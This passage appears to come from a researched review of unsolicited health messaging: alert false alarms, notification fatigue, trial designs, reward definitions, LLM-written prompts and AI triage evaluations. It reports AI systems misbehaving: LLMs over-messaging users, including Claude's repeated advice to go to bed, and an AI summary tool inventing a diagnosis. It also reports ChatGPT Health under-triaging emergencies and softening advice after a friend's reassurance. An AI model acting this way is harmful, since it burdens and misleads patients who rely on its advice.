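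People who already have AF may react more strongly. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) compared 83 patients who used a wearable with similar patients who did not. The wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment. One in five felt anxious after irregular rhythm notifications and always contacted a doctor. Over nine months, the wearable users also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations (procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm).

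A larger comparison, *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, matched patients in a group of 16,320 with AF and followed them for 90 days. Wearable users again received more care, especially ablations, but their pulse rates were no better controlled. Researchers did not randomly assign devices in either study. Anxious patients may be more likely to buy a watch, and patients planning an ablation have good reason to monitor their rhythm. An ablation can also be the right treatment, so more procedures are not necessarily harmful.

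The evidence on extra tests is more direct for people who see a doctor because of an alert. *From wrist to heart*, a review, describes a Mayo Clinic evaluation of patients who came in after their Apple Watch detected an abnormal pulse. Most had diagnostic tests, but only a minority received a diagnosis that called for action. The review also cites a link between false atrial fibrillation alerts and a lower sense of physical well-being and less confidence in managing chronic symptoms.

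### When an alert reaches a clinical team

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who else sees it. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, interviewed 58 people with psychosis in six areas of the United Kingdom. The interviewers described a planned system that would use phone questionnaires and sensor data to predict relapses and alert the person, their clinicians or both.

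Several participants feared that clinicians would believe a wrong alert. One imagined feeling "blamed or singled out for something that I haven't done". Others expected a forced return to hospital or a higher dose of medication, and some had been through such treatment before. Participants also said a false warning could be self-fulfilling if it made a healthy person dwell on relapse until the stress caused one. One participant would agree to use the system only if wrong alerts did not stay on their record.

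Another concern was that repeated false alarms could erode trust. One participant compared them to the boy who cried wolf, and another had already stopped paying attention to the stress feature on a commercial wearable because it was so often wrong. Clinicians might also lose trust and then overlook a correct alert.

But many participants were not very worried about false alarms, provided that a person checked each alert and talked to them before doing anything. Some would even welcome a mistaken warning as a reminder to look after themselves. Much depended on their relationship with the clinical team. One participant, who had experience of two teams, thought the system would be useful with one but would lead to hospital admission with the other. The algorithm's error rate would be the same with both, but false alarms would do that person far more harm with the second team. A developer therefore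 cannot choose a threshold from accuracy data alone, and a hospital that adopts the system should decide how staff will respond to alerts before it switches them on.

The participants were giving opinions about a system none of them had used. They were well enough to be interviewed and in contact with mental health services, so the study left out people who avoid those services, perhaps because they distrust them most. The fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it happens.

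### False reassurance

Cohen and colleagues, who warned of false reassurance, estimated that about 21 percent of people who get no alert have hypertension, MedTech Dive reports. Not getting an alert is therefore a poor reason to skip a blood pressure check.

In the interview study *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients who recorded their own ECGs felt safe when the algorithm classified the result as normal and anxious when it did not. A month without alerts may reassure people less than these explicit results did. Some of Eisner and colleagues' participants expected a missed relapse to do more damage than a false alarm. They could correct a false alarm in conversation, but a person who trusts the system may put off seeking help until they no longer want it.

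A designer can account for false reassurance in the sending rule by adding its harm to *B*, since a correct alert also keeps a sick person from wrongly concluding that they are well. That lowers the threshold and produces more false alarms. Telling users plainly how many cases the system misses can reduce false reassurance without adding false alarms. Apple's set-up warning does part of this, but "nearly six in ten people with hypertension will not be notified" would be harder to misread.

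### Conditions that would otherwise go unnoticed

The heart studies also support the main argument for unsolicited alerts, that people without complaints may still be ill. Two people in the Michigan study took the alert to their own doctors and were diagnosed with AF. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, patients who could not feel their episodes called tracking invaluable because they would not have known about them otherwise. None of the 220 people with confirmed AF in the Japanese study had reported a diagnosis when they enrolled.

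What happened to those 220 people weakens the reply. A year after enrolling, 105 had no recorded diagnosis, although 44 of the 220 had not answered the final questionnaire. The researchers did not tell participants what the cardiologists had found, so they had only the monitor's alert to go on. People without palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeing a doctor compared with those who had them. An alert is most valuable to people without symptoms, who were the least likely to act on it. Kakei and colleagues add that ignoring a single alert may have been reasonable when 87 percent of alerted people had no confirmed AF.

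A second measurement can make a low threshold more tolerable. Suppose the 58,500 alerted people in the worked example each record an ECG on their watch. The meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* reports 86 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity for automatic readings. If the two tests' errors are independent, 7,740 people with the condition and 2,970 without it get a second positive result. The share of correct warnings rises from 15 to 72 percent, and more than 46,000 healthy people can stop after a recording that takes less than a minute.

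Designers can therefore word the initial message as a request for another reading, and advise people to see a doctor only if the second result is also positive. Apple's request for seven days of cuff readings works this way. The method depends on people taking the second reading. In the Michigan study, where staff asked for ECGs, 59 of 74 people sent at least one. Requiring a second positive result also misses more cases. In the example, 1,260 people with the condition get a normal second result, and they may then be harder to persuade to see a doctor than if they had received no message.

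## Choosing how often and when to send

The sending rule applies to each message separately, so a walking prompt that passes at 10 a.m. may pass again at noon and 3 p.m. every day. That would be about a thousand prompts a year, more than anyone wants. Too many messages cause notification fatigue, in which people pay less attention to messages or leave the service. Someone who mutes the app to avoid walking prompts will also miss its warning about their heart.

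### Habituation, burden and disengagement

Fatigue can mean that people stop noticing messages, find them annoying, or stop using the service. These problems need different remedies, so a designer should look for each separately.

| Problem | What happens | How it shows in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | The person responds less to a repeated message | The gap between what people do with a message and without one shrinks over the weeks |
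| Burden | Messages cost the person effort, interruption or irritation | Poor ratings, complaints, muted topics; people may still be responding |
| Disengagement | The person stops using the service | A run of days with no app use, no replies or no data from the watch |

*Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) describes measuring burden directly, by having participants in the HeartSteps walking study rate it every evening. Researchers studying the British alcohol app Drink Less dated disengagement from the first day of at least seven in a row without opening the app. People can disengage quickly. *Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention* reports that use of an app called Gambling Habit Hacker fell from 98.3 percent of participants in the first week of a four-week trial to 48.3 percent in the fourth. Messages may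 not be the cause, since people also abandon apps that never send any.

A falling click rate could come from any of the three. If the most irritated users leave first, the click rate among those who remain may hold steady even as the service loses people. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can reflect disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. An app that treats an unanswered question as a sign of an ordinary day will overlook the people it has annoyed most.

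Habituation may be partly reversible. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) models people whose response to prompts weakens with repetition and partly recovers during a pause. If that is right, a week without prompts can restore some of their effect, though not for someone who has already deleted the app.

### How a micro-randomized trial works

To find out whether a message works, researchers need to know what the person would have done without it. In a micro-randomized trial, they estimate this by randomly choosing, many times for each participant, whether to send one. HeartSteps, an early and influential example, tested suggestions to walk or to break up long periods of sitting.

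1. The researchers set the decision points. HeartSteps had five a day, at times the users had picked.
2. The software checks whether the person is available. If a message would be unsafe, impractical or too burdensome at that moment, it sends nothing and the moment does not count.
3. Chance decides. HeartSteps sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6, or three a day on average. The team had planned for two and raised the number after a pilot, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021).
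4. The software records a short-term outcome, here the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The team worried that a full hour would contain too much ordinary walking to reveal the effect of a brief suggestion to stand up.
5. The researchers compare the average outcome after a message with the average after none, and check whether the difference changes over time or between kinds of message.

Each participant supplies many comparisons, so a small trial yields a lot of data. Five decision points a day for 42 days give each person 210, and *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) counts 7,770 for 37 HeartSteps participants.

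The design measures how one more message affects a person who already gets several a day. Because everyone in the trial has roughly the same schedule, the trial cannot show whether the schedule as a whole helps people or wears them out. Researchers would need to compare separate groups on different schedules to learn that.

### Early gains that fade

HeartSteps ran for six weeks with 44 adults. On average, a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to the usual 253 in the next half-hour, a 14 percent increase that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect declined steeply from 167 extra steps, or 66 percent, at the start. If it fell at a steady rate, the average of 35 implies that it would have reached zero in the fourth week.

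The kind of suggestion also mattered. Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at the start and 59 on average, while suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect on steps. Step counts may understate the effect of the second kind, because a person can stand up and stretch without taking many steps.

A newer, longer trial also found its clearest effect early. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) analysed 70,552 randomizations among 108 heart patients over six months. The patients chose four times a day, and at each one they had a 25 percent chance of getting a text, so they received about one a day. In the first 30 days, a text raised the next hour's steps by 17 percent among Fitbit wearers. The rise among Apple Watch wearers was 10 percent and could have been chance. After that, the results differed between the two devices.

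The texts in this trial took account of the weather, the time of day and the day of the week, and about half of them used the patient's name. The name, time of day and weekday made no consistent difference. However, the comparison groups were small, and the patients had chosen the times themselves, so texts sent at inconvenient times, such as during a meeting, might still work less well. The results suggest that asking people for suitable times is a sensible first step and that adding a name to the message is unlikely to help much.

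### Opening an app and changing a habit

Drink Less is an app that asks heavy drinkers in the United Kingdom to keep a diary of their drinking. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a 30-day micro-randomized trial with 349 new users. Every evening at eight, each user had a 60 percent chance of getting a notification. The researchers recorded whether the user opened the app within the next hour.

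Users opened the app in the first hour on about 13 percent of evenings with a notification and 3.6 percent of evenings without one. After adjustment, a notification made opening 3.5 times as likely. Over 24 hours, it made opening only 1.3 times as likely, raising the rate from 28 percent to about 35 percent. Every 100 notifications therefore produced about nine extra openings in the first hour but only about seven over the whole day, so some users had probably just opened the app earlier than they otherwise would have.

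This trial did have groups on different schedules. Half of the users who got the standard daily notification had stopped using the app by day 11, compared with day 7 for those who got none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had recruited only 598 of the 2,000 people they wanted, so they could easily have missed a real one. The figures are still weak evidence against the idea that a daily reminder drives people away. Users without notifications had slightly fewer sessions, but their typical session was longer, at 43 seconds versus 36.

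Bell and colleagues did not detect habituation but could not rule it out. Their estimates are compatible with anything from a loss of about half the effect over 30 days to a gain of about 40 percent.

None of this shows whether anyone drank less. The diary entries were too patchy for the researchers to use, partly because people filled in several days at once. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial that did measure behaviour, in people with high blood pressure. Notifications increased use of the app but did not increase short-term activity or reduce salt intake. A company that reports only app openings has therefore shown that people notice its reminders, which is necessary for a health benefit but not sufficient.

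### Letting an algorithm choose

The DIAMANTE trial tested a contextual bandit, a type of learning algorithm, on people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each morning the algorithm chose a type of feedback on the previous day's steps, a type of motivational message, and one of four periods between 8 am and 8 pm for sending them. It could also choose to omit either message.

The algorithm used Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible effects on the coming day's steps for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest value. An option with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets picked and tried. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the algorithm picks the better options more often.

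*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 weeks of these messages with randomly chosen ones and with a single weekly question about mood. The messages per day in the table are calculated from how often each group got "none".

| Group | Feedback and motivational messages per day | Estimated rise in daily steps |
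| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 1.85 | 606 (19%) |
| Random choice | 1.56 | 59 (1.6%) |
| Weekly mood question only | 0 | 136 (3.9%) |

The gain of 600 steps is useful, but good timing may not have caused it. The algorithm skipped the motivational message on 9 percent of days, against 24 percent in the random group, so its users got about 18 percent more messages. They also recorded fewer steps on the first day, 2,277 on average, against about 3,500 and 3,700 in the other groups, which left more room for improvement. The researchers had planned for 276 people but analysed 168. They measured steps, not blood sugar, and did not know whether anyone had read the messages.

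A larger trial by an overlapping team had less encouraging results. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) sent texts to 1,121 adults for 60 days. One group got daily mental health tips from an algorithm designed to raise their mood ratings, another got random tips, and the third got only the mood question that every group received. Depression scores fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference between the groups. People with mild symptoms did better with the algorithm than with random tips, but this result came from an exploratory analysis done after the main comparison had found no significant difference. Because every group got the mood question, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened without any texts.

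The replies to that question are more relevant to setting a frequency. People who got no tips answered it 81 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the random group and 74 percent in the algorithm's group. Who got tips was decided at random, so this is fairly direct evidence that one kind of message can reduce attention to another. The drop was modest, but the analysis may understate the problem because it left out 54 people who had texted "STOP".

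### What to reward

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Dempsey, 2025) describes an algorithm that sent reminders when the participant was likely to open the app in the next 30 minutes. The algorithm was meant to spare people useless reminders. Defining the reward was one of the main difficulties.

Part of the difficulty is that a person may be likely to open the app with or without a reminder. Take these invented figures:

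| Time | Opens the app without a reminder | Opens it with one | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pm | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| 3 pm | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

An algorithm that maximises openings after a reminder will choose 8 pm, when the reminder is nearly useless because users tend to open the app then anyway. To choose 3 pm, it has to estimate how much a reminder increases openings at each time, which it can only do by sometimes sending nothing and comparing the results. This mistake could happen in practice, because Drink Less users already tended to open the app at around 8 pm.

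Rewarding taps on the notification itself is worse. Nobody can tap a message that the system did not send, so silence always scores zero and sending never scores less. Without a limit, the algorithm will learn to send at every opportunity. The designer can correct this by charging for each message:

*R* = *Y* − *A* × *c*(*n*)

*Y* is the health outcome, such as extra steps. *A* is 1 if the system sends a message and 0 if it does not, and *c*(*n*) is the burden of the *n*th message that day. DIAMANTE used steps as its reward, and the published description mentions no penalty for interrupting people. Under that reward, sending no message was the better choice only when it seemed likely to lead to more walking.

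LLMs that decide when to send messages can also send too many if they aren't told what they have already sent. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people described moments from their past week, and versions of ChatGPT-4o decided whether each moment called for a message about exercise. The models judged each moment separately, with no record of earlier messages, and chose to send in 2,345 of 3,600 decisions (65 percent). At that rate, a system that checked once an hour for 12 hours would send about eight messages a day. Participants were recalling moments, not living through them, so the figure is weak evidence of how annoyed they would have been. But even if each message seemed reasonable alone, a day of them could be intolerable, as with Claude's repeated advice to go to bed.

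### Noticing a reminder and being able to use it

A small Dutch study shows that a response can be far from the intended result. In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application*, Wang, Sporrel and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to time reminders to walk or run, up to 14 a week. The timing depended on the hour, the day, the person's calendar, and the time since their last exercise or reminder. Seven people received a total of 79 reminders in one week.

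Participants clicked on 18 of the reminders, usually within 50 minutes. One participant clicked on most of the reminders but never exercised, while three others clicked on only a few but did exercise afterwards. An algorithm rewarded for clicks would have scored its timing as most successful for the participant who never exercised.

The participants' accounts explain some of this. They could often look at the phone but not go out, because they were busy or the weather was bad. One described repeatedly thinking "Now I can't, now I can't" and said that it felt like giving up. Being reminded of a failure burdened this person more than the interruption did. Most participants wanted about an hour between the reminder and the exercise, so a system that waits for a free moment may send the reminder too late. A message at 4 pm about a free hour at 5 pm would suit them better.

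The paper also reports that four of the six exercise sessions that week took place within five hours of a reminder. This is weak evidence that the reminders worked. With 1.6 reminders per person per day, the five-hour periods after them could cover about eight hours of the day, so many sessions would fall inside one by chance. The study had no comparison group that week.

Of seven people, three wanted more reminders, two wanted fewer and two were content with the number. No single cap would have suited them all, which is a good reason to let people set their own.

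### A daily message budget

Suppose a system could send three messages today: a reminder to take a blood pressure reading after an alert, a suggestion to take a walk and a suggestion to go to bed earlier. The expected benefit of each message is the chance that the user acts on it multiplied by the value if they do. The first message of the day has a burden of 1, the second 2 and the third 4. The numbers are invented.

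| Message | Expected benefit | Burden if sent in this order | Running total of benefit minus burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure reading | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Walk | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Earlier bedtime | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The system should send two messages. If three separate features each checked their own message against a burden of 1, all three messages would pass, because each is worth sending by itself. But the user would end the day worse off than with the blood pressure reminder alone.

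Order matters too, because the system can rarely predict in the morning which messages will be useful at night. If a general tip worth 1.5 becomes available at breakfast, its benefit exceeds the burden of a first message, but sending it raises the burden of each later one. Sending the tip and the blood pressure reminder without the walking prompt gives 1.5 + 6 − 3 = 4.5, and sending all three gives 3.5. Both are worse than the 6 available without the tip. A breakfast message is therefore worth sending only if its benefit exceeds 3, the benefit of the walking prompt it displaces.

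The burden should also rise when a person has been ignoring messages. If it doubles to 2, 4 and 8, sending one message gives a total of 4 and sending two gives 3, so the system should send only the blood pressure reminder.

Algorithms can learn to ration their messages, but only if they are trained with a limit in place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, trained several algorithms on simulated runners, using records of about 406,000 real runs and Dutch weather data. With a limit of 14 notifications a week, one algorithm at first used them all early in the week, then learned to spread them out, and later learned to save them for good running weather and hold back after a run. Another algorithm was trained without a limit, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers imposed one. A company that adds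 a limit to a finished algorithm should therefore retrain it. The simulated runners could forget a notification but never got annoyed by one, so the study cannot show whether 14 is the right number.

### Limits to build in

| Limit | A workable rule | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cap | All routine prompts draw on one daily allowance | Judgement, with indirect support from the texting trial in which tips reduced replies to the mood question |
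| Quiet hours | No routine prompts during the person's usual sleep or at times they block | Judgement |
| Back-off | After a week without a response, pause and then try once | Rules under trial |
| Cancellation | Drop the prompt if the person has already done what it suggests | Simulation and common sense |
| Urgent alerts | Ignore the cap and the quiet hours | Judgement |

These trials do not establish how many messages are best. HeartSteps sent about three a day and the heart patients got about one, but the studies differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which is better. One routine prompt a day is a cautious starting point, and people who want more can ask for it. Legally required break reminders have to go out regardless, so senders must plan other messages around them. The channel may also impose limits. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery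 Constraints* (2026) addresses such limits for a chatbot that sends maternal and infant health messages through WhatsApp in Nigeria.

Several of the trials sent messages only during the day or at times users had chosen. This was sensible, but it means the trials cannot show how a prompt at midnight affects people. Quiet hours should follow each person's sleep schedule, because a fixed period from 10 pm to 7 am would still let messages wake a night nurse at noon. When quiet hours end, the system should discard prompts that are out of date instead of delivering them all at once.

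Wysa, a mental health chatbot, has the most detailed rules for cutting back messages when someone stops responding. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test these rules on people aged 45 or over with chronic pain and depression or anxiety. If someone ignores the evening check-ins for a week but answers a morning one, the app stops the evening check-ins. If someone does not use the app for seven days, it announces a pause, lets them opt back in, and stops notifications for three days. It then sends one message with a tool that helped them before or suits their stated problems, and returns to the earlier schedule.

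Resuming two check-ins a day after the pause is doubtful, because a person who ignored them before may well ignore them again. A slower schedule would be safer until they respond. The planned trials measure app use first and symptoms second, so they may favour rules that increase app use over rules that reduce symptoms.

Cheng and colleagues also recognise that silence can be a bad sign. If a person's score on a short weekly questionnaire about depression and anxiety gets worse, the app goes back to two check-ins a day, regardless of its other rules. This protects people who are struggling if the system has learned to message them less often. But it works only if they fill in the questionnaire, and someone who has stopped opening the app probably will not.

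Urgent alerts need a separate route that bypasses the cap and the back-off rules. A person who has ignored 20 walking prompts should still hear about a dangerous heart rhythm. After an urgent alert, the system should hold back routine prompts for the rest of the day, because the alert has already taken much of the person's attention. The list of urgent conditions should be short and fixed in advance, and a team whose success depends on app use should not be able to add to it.

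## Writing the message and checking its advice

Clinicians can write the messages in advance, or an LLM can write each one when it is needed. This choice determines how much of the advice anyone can check before it is sent, and whether the message can respond to what the person has said.

### Three designs

| Design | What picks the kind of message | Who or what words it | What a reviewer can check beforehand |
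| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed text | A rule, chance or a bandit | Clinicians or psychologists | Every sentence |
| Hybrid | A bandit | An LLM | The list of message types and the LLM's instructions |
| Generated | An LLM | The same LLM | The LLM's instructions |

A doctor can read all 200 messages in a fixed library, but nobody can read a million new messages a day. If one in 10,000 of those were harmful, people would receive 100 harmful messages daily. People who write fixed messages don't know who will receive them, so a sentence that suits most people also reaches the few it harms. But the company can correct a fixed sentence for everyone with one edit.

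The wording of messages in the hybrid design needs the same checks as in the generated design. The hybrid's bandit may select the benefits of walking as today's topic, and the company can inspect how it made that selection, but the bandit doesn't control what the LLM says about those benefits.

The chatbot Tessa shows the risk of changing a product's design after its script has been approved. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered it as a prevention programme with scripted replies. In 2023 the association took it offline after users reported that it was recommending calorie deficits and regular weighing, which can make an eating disorder worse. NPR reported that the company running Tessa had added a generative AI feature. Users had asked Tessa questions, so the advice was not unsolicited, but the people who approved the original script had not approved it.

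### A field trial of the three designs

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs over four weeks. The 54 active participants were mostly young adults at a university. Once a day, at a time they chose, they answered a few questions about their mood and confidence and wrote about their day. The app then randomly picked one of five methods to produce a message encouraging exercise, and the participant rated how helpful the message was.

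| Method | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed text, chosen at random | 2.62 |
| Fixed text, chosen by a bandit | 2.76 |
| Type chosen by a bandit, worded by an LLM | 3.79 |
| Type and wording chosen by an LLM | 3.79 |
| The same, with the person's recent messages and ratings | 3.89 |

Having an LLM write the message raised the rating by about one point out of five. The bandit made no detectable difference, even though it was learning from these same ratings, but it had little data to learn from. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the same trial, reports 941 rated messages, fewer than 200 for each method.

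The comparison was also uneven. Song and colleagues note that the LLM's messages were longer than the fixed ones, which may have made them seem more personal. The LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, was also given what participants had written about their day, while the fixed messages could not reflect it. In interviews, people described getting these fixed replies as being ignored, for instance when someone wrote about a relative's death and got a generic reply. One participant said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing."

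An app that can only send back a stock sentence should therefore not invite people to write about their day. But the result may not apply to most unsolicited messages. Someone whose watch buzzes at 3 p.m. hasn't just written a paragraph, so an LLM has less to respond to and may have a smaller advantage over a well-written fixed message.

Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their activity, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the downsides of inactivity, or comparing them with others. When the LLM chose the technique, it described benefits 60 to 70 percent of the time. The bandit used the four more evenly, and some interviewees liked discovering approaches they would not have picked themselves. But benefit messages got the best ratings, averaging 3.74 against 2.93 for messages about downsides, so the LLM's heavy use of them was not clearly a mistake.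 The better argument for the hybrid is that a company can explain why it sent a given type of message.

The trial's outcomes did not include physical activity or safety. The LLM was instructed to avoid harmful language and unsupported assumptions, but that does not show that its messages did so. Only 28 people completed the motivation questionnaires both before and after the trial, and their answers showed no clear change.

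More elaborate personalisation may not help much either. In the study of remembered moments described earlier, Hofer and colleagues also gave the LLM each person's personality traits, but this did not detectably improve individual messages. Extra training and retrieved examples had no consistent advantage over a simple prompt. A developer with limited time should probably prioritise checking the facts in a message over matching its tone to the reader's personality.

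### GPT-4 as a coach for heart patients

In *The Last JITAI?*, Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the generated design for cardiac rehabilitation, the exercise and support people get after heart trouble. They used three invented people, not real patients, and put each in five situations with details such as the time, the weather and the person's mood. In June 2023 they had GPT-4 decide, ten times for each situation, whether to send a message and what it should say. Ten health professionals and ten laypeople did the same task.

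A further 27 laypeople and 11 professionals then rated the 450 responses, at first without knowing their source. On a seven-point scale of appropriateness, GPT-4 averaged 5.46, the professionals 4.59 and the laypeople 4.58. GPT-4 also led on the other ratings, including expected effectiveness. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could write an appealing exercise prompt, but weaker evidence about clinical judgement because, as Haag and colleagues acknowledge, health professionals do not normally write phone notifications of 75 characters or fewer.

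The researchers assessed safety only indirectly, by searching the professionals' optional comments for signs of possible harm. They found such signs in 3 percent of comments on GPT-4's responses (about 2 of 78) and 11 percent of comments on the professionals' own responses (about 8 of 74). One of these comments concerned a suggestion that someone getting over a cold take a light walk. A rater who left no comment may have missed a problem.

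The invented patients also had no hidden conditions or outdated records, so the study could not show how GPT-4 would handle missing or false information. Haag and colleagues suggest that, where mistakes could be more serious, clinicians could define situations in which the system sends nothing. This is worth adopting for exercise prompts too. For example, if a user has reported a fever, ordinary software can block every exercise prompt, whatever the LLM drafts.

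### Missing and invented facts

A suggestion that is harmless to most people can be unsafe for someone whose record lacks one important fact.

| Missing fact | Prompt | Possible problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy | "Unwind in a hot tub tonight." | Overheating in early pregnancy may harm the fetus |
| A statin prescription | "Start the day with a grapefruit." | Grapefruit raises the blood level of some statins |
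| A sprained ankle | "Take the stairs today." | Climbing may aggravate the injury |
| Heart failure | "Drink two more glasses of water." | Some patients have to limit fluids |
| An eating disorder | "You are 300 calories over your goal." | The person may respond by eating too little |

More data reduces this problem but cannot remove it. An empty medication list may mean that the person takes no medication, or that their pharmacy isn't connected. Developers should therefore check whether each suggestion would still be safe if the system lacked the most important fact about the recipient. "Consider an easier day" would usually be safe, but "Run 5 km" would not.

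Clinical approval does not make a message suitable for everyone. Psychologists wrote the fixed messages in the university trial, one of which began, "Skipping your 30-minute walk today increases your risk of weight gain". This might be acceptable for a typical student, but it is a poor message to send to someone recovering from anorexia. In a 2017 survey of 105 people with eating disorders, Levinson and colleagues found that about three-quarters had used the calorie tracker MyFitnessPal, and 73 percent of those users thought it had contributed at least somewhat to their disorder. The survey recorded users' views of a tracking app and did not measure the effects of unsolicited prompts, but it is reason enough to leave calories and weight out of messages unless the person has asked for them.

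LLMs can also invent facts, and some instructions encourage it. The trial's LLM could choose to compare the user with other people, following an example that said many others in the group were meeting their walking goals. The listed inputs included the user's scores and diary entry but nothing about anyone else's walking, so the LLM had no basis for such a claim. The fixed version also made this claim whether or not it was true. A company that uses comparisons should calculate them from real data and have software insert the figure.

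### False and outdated records

An accurate system can send a bad message if the record it reads is wrong. In July 2025 Fortune reported that a patient in London had been invited to a diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his medical record that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and included a made-up hospital address. The National Health Service said a member of staff had spotted the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

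The invitation was reasonable for anyone whose record listed diabetes. A human reviewer caught the error, yet the false diagnosis still entered the record. The software could have prevented this by keeping the AI's summary out of the record until someone approved a specific version. As another safeguard, the invitation could have stated its reason: "Your record lists type 2 diabetes. If this is wrong, tell us here."

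Other records are true when entered but become false later. In a 2016 essay in the New York Times, Amy Pittman described recording her miscarriage in a pregnancy app. Months later, near her original due date, a box of baby formula arrived at her home. The app had shared her details with marketers, but they had apparently not learned of the miscarriage.

Pittman had done everything a user could do to correct the record, but many apps don't allow even that. Nazanin Andalibi, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 166 pregnancy apps and found that most made no provision for a loss. If users can't report a loss, nothing prompts the app to stop its weekly updates about the baby's growth.

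A correction should cancel messages already waiting and reach every company that received the original fact. Each fact also needs a date and a source. A pregnancy entered ten months ago has certainly ended, so an app should stop relying on it even if the user has said nothing, but it should not assume that there is now a baby.

OpenAI warns users of Health in ChatGPT that a medication may stay listed after they stop taking it. Users can review their conditions and medications, remove old entries and add missing ones, but few will do this regularly. They are more likely to notice an outdated entry if it appears in the message that relies on it, as in "This suggestion assumes you still take metoprolol."

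### Reassurance when care is urgent

The most dangerous mistake is to tell someone who needs emergency care that they can wait. Triage means deciding how soon a person needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than they need. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the first version of OpenAI's health feature on 7 January. Researchers began testing its triage two days later, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls their study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

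*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The model was GPT-5-mini in "thinking" mode. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it recommended a less urgent option than the emergency department.

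That figure comes from only two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned a severe asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The model made no such errors in 128 responses in a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. It did well on textbook emergencies but was less reliable when the danger lay in how the illness might progress. In the asthma case, it identified a warning sign in the blood results but discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

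All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version that included laboratory results, and some replies treated normal values as reassuring. The numbers are small, but the pattern matters for unsolicited messages because a new laboratory result can prompt ChatGPT to send one. A message that begins with the normal results could make an urgent result seem less serious.

The model also recommended too much care at times. It advised a doctor's visit in 65 percent of responses to cases that people could have managed at home, though it never sent them to an emergency department. In borderline cases, adding a remark from a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

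Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues challenge the 52 percent figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the original cases, without the 16 variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health.

| How the models received and answered the four emergency cases | Under-triage |
| --- | --- |
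| Original wording and answer form | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered in ordinary prose | 50% |
| The same rewrite, answered with one letter | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care that day, which the graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that the 52 percent figure should not be read as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT misses. But their study does not show that the models triage safely, because in every format, most answers to the asthma case without test results scored below the emergency level.

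Their other finding matters more for writing messages. In 60 percent of prose answers, the advice depended on information the model did not have, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". This is sensible in a conversation because the patient can check and reply. A notification may never get a reply, so it should include only conditions the person can check alone, and say what to do if they can't. Some answers to the ketoacidosis case did this well, telling the patient to go to the emergency department if their readings were high or they had no way to test.

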